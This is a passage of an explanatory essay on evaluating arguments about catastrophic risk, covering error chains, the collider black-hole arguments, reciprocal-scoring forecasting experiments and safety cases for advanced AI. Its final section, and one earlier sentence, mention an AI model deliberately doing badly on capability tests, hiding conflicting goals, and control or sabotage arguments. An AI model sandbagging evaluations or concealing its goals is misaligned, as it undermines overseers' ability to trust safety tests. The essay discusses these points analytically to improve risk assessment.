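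Ord and colleagues argue that we needn't fear dropping a pencil just because any argument might be flawed. They say nobody can think of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends taking a warning seriously at a low probability if the possible harm is huge, and adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

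### Testing one link at a time

Many arguments about risk are chains, in which every step has to hold. A paper on whether the Brookhaven collider could turn the Earth into an exotic kind of matter needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was:

1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%

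Ord and colleagues split an argument into the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation, which shows what kind of check each part needs. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones, a calculation mistake that a second team could have caught. Castle Bravo's designers understood the theory but left something out of the model, so a second team would have needed to build its own model to catch the mistake.

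Breaking a judgment into parts also lets people test some of them when they can't test the whole. Physicists could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse without testing whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Suppose the layperson who split an AI catastrophe into three conditions gives a 60% chance that a system able to cause one exists, 30% that its goals conflict with ours, and 50% that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying these gives 9%. If tests showed that such a system existed, her estimate would rise to 15%. If they instead showed that its goals conflicted with ours, her estimate would rise to 30%, but this is harder to test because a system with such goals might hide them.

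Mistakes in the parts also build up. Someone who gives each of five conditions an 80% chance gets 33% for all five together. The answer should have been 59% if the right figure for each was 90%, or 17% if it was 70%. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but an optimist or a pessimist will tend to make them all in the same direction. The list will also leave out any condition nobody thought of.

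Several independent arguments for the same conclusion are much safer than one long one. Physicists had three reasons to think that the Large Hadron Collider would not make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If both of those arguments failed, very dense stars would still trap such black holes, and the survival of those stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. But if they shared an assumption with a 0.1% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 0.1%.

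Splitting an argument into steps helps outsiders because someone who could never judge the whole argument may be able to judge one step. Perry, for example, needed to attack only one of Kelvin's assumptions. But refuting a step defeats only the arguments that depend on it, and showing that a safety argument fails does not show that the machine is dangerous.

### Paying people to predict their opponents

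In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they published a joint analysis, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising for most others. They could settle the matter because they had reports from thousands of people. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who spent weeks arguing about AI had no comparable data, and their estimates hardly moved.

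*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that nobody will see answered. The method divides forecasters with good records into separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because the most accurate answer is the natural one to pick if everyone expects the others to aim at the truth. But if everyone expected the others to write "zero" without thinking, writing "zero" would be rewarded too, so forecasters have to believe that some of the others will think the question through.

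To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error (lower is better) |
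|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Those closest to what happened | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to what happened | −0.87 |

On this measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring. On a second measure, which also used the forecasters' estimates of their own uncertainty, it did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still beat the control group. So people seem to take about as much care when they try to match good forecasters as when they try to match reality. The experiment doesn't show that matching a panel brings anyone closer to the truth on questions where the panel has had no feedback, such as AI catastrophe.

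A second study suggests that separate teams of forecasters can agree on how policies rank and still greatly underestimate deaths. In August 2020 two teams of good forecasters, who had no contact with each other, estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 possible policies. They ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, and some of the ranking matched later research. But their median estimate of deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

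Reciprocal scoring also discourages dissent. Someone with information that the other team lacks will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Sharing works for facts that persuade people once they know them, but not for an argument that the others have heard and rejected. Under this system, Perry would have scored better in 1895 by predicting that physicists would agree with Kelvin.

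*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends the method for the largest risks, along with scoring how insightful people's explanations are. This would help an outsider who wants a careful consensus to defer to, but a dissenter would benefit only from the scoring of explanations, and only if the judges could recognise a good argument for a view they didn't hold.

### Safety cases

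Companies in some dangerous industries have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice goes back to the nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers should start the safety case when they start designing the system, and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

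Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to the most advanced AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites several proposals from 2024 and 2025. One is a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Another sketches an argument that people could keep a model under control even if it tried to misbehave.

An argument of the first kind might run as follows:

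1. An amateur would need help with certain tasks to carry out a serious attack.
2. The company's tests cover all those tasks.
3. The model fails the tests.
4. The testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.
5. So the model can't give an amateur the help needed for a serious attack.

The layout makes it easier to see what is missing. The second step could fail as Bravo's model did, by leaving out something nobody thought relevant. The third is a plain matter of fact. The fourth is harder to judge if the model can tell it is being tested and does badly on purpose.

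A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case the year before, but it had missed the danger. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Ord and colleagues suggest countering this kind of bias by having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and then letting each criticise the other repeatedly.

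The second team can come from outside the organization. In 2025 Anthropic published a written argument that one of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR reviewed it and accepted the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

A published case gives someone who distrusts the experts specific claims to attack, which most disputes about AI lack. A security researcher could refute the third step, perhaps in an afternoon, by getting the model to do one of the tasks it supposedly can't do. To try, she needs the list of tasks and access to the model without the safeguards ordinary users face, and only the company can give her those.
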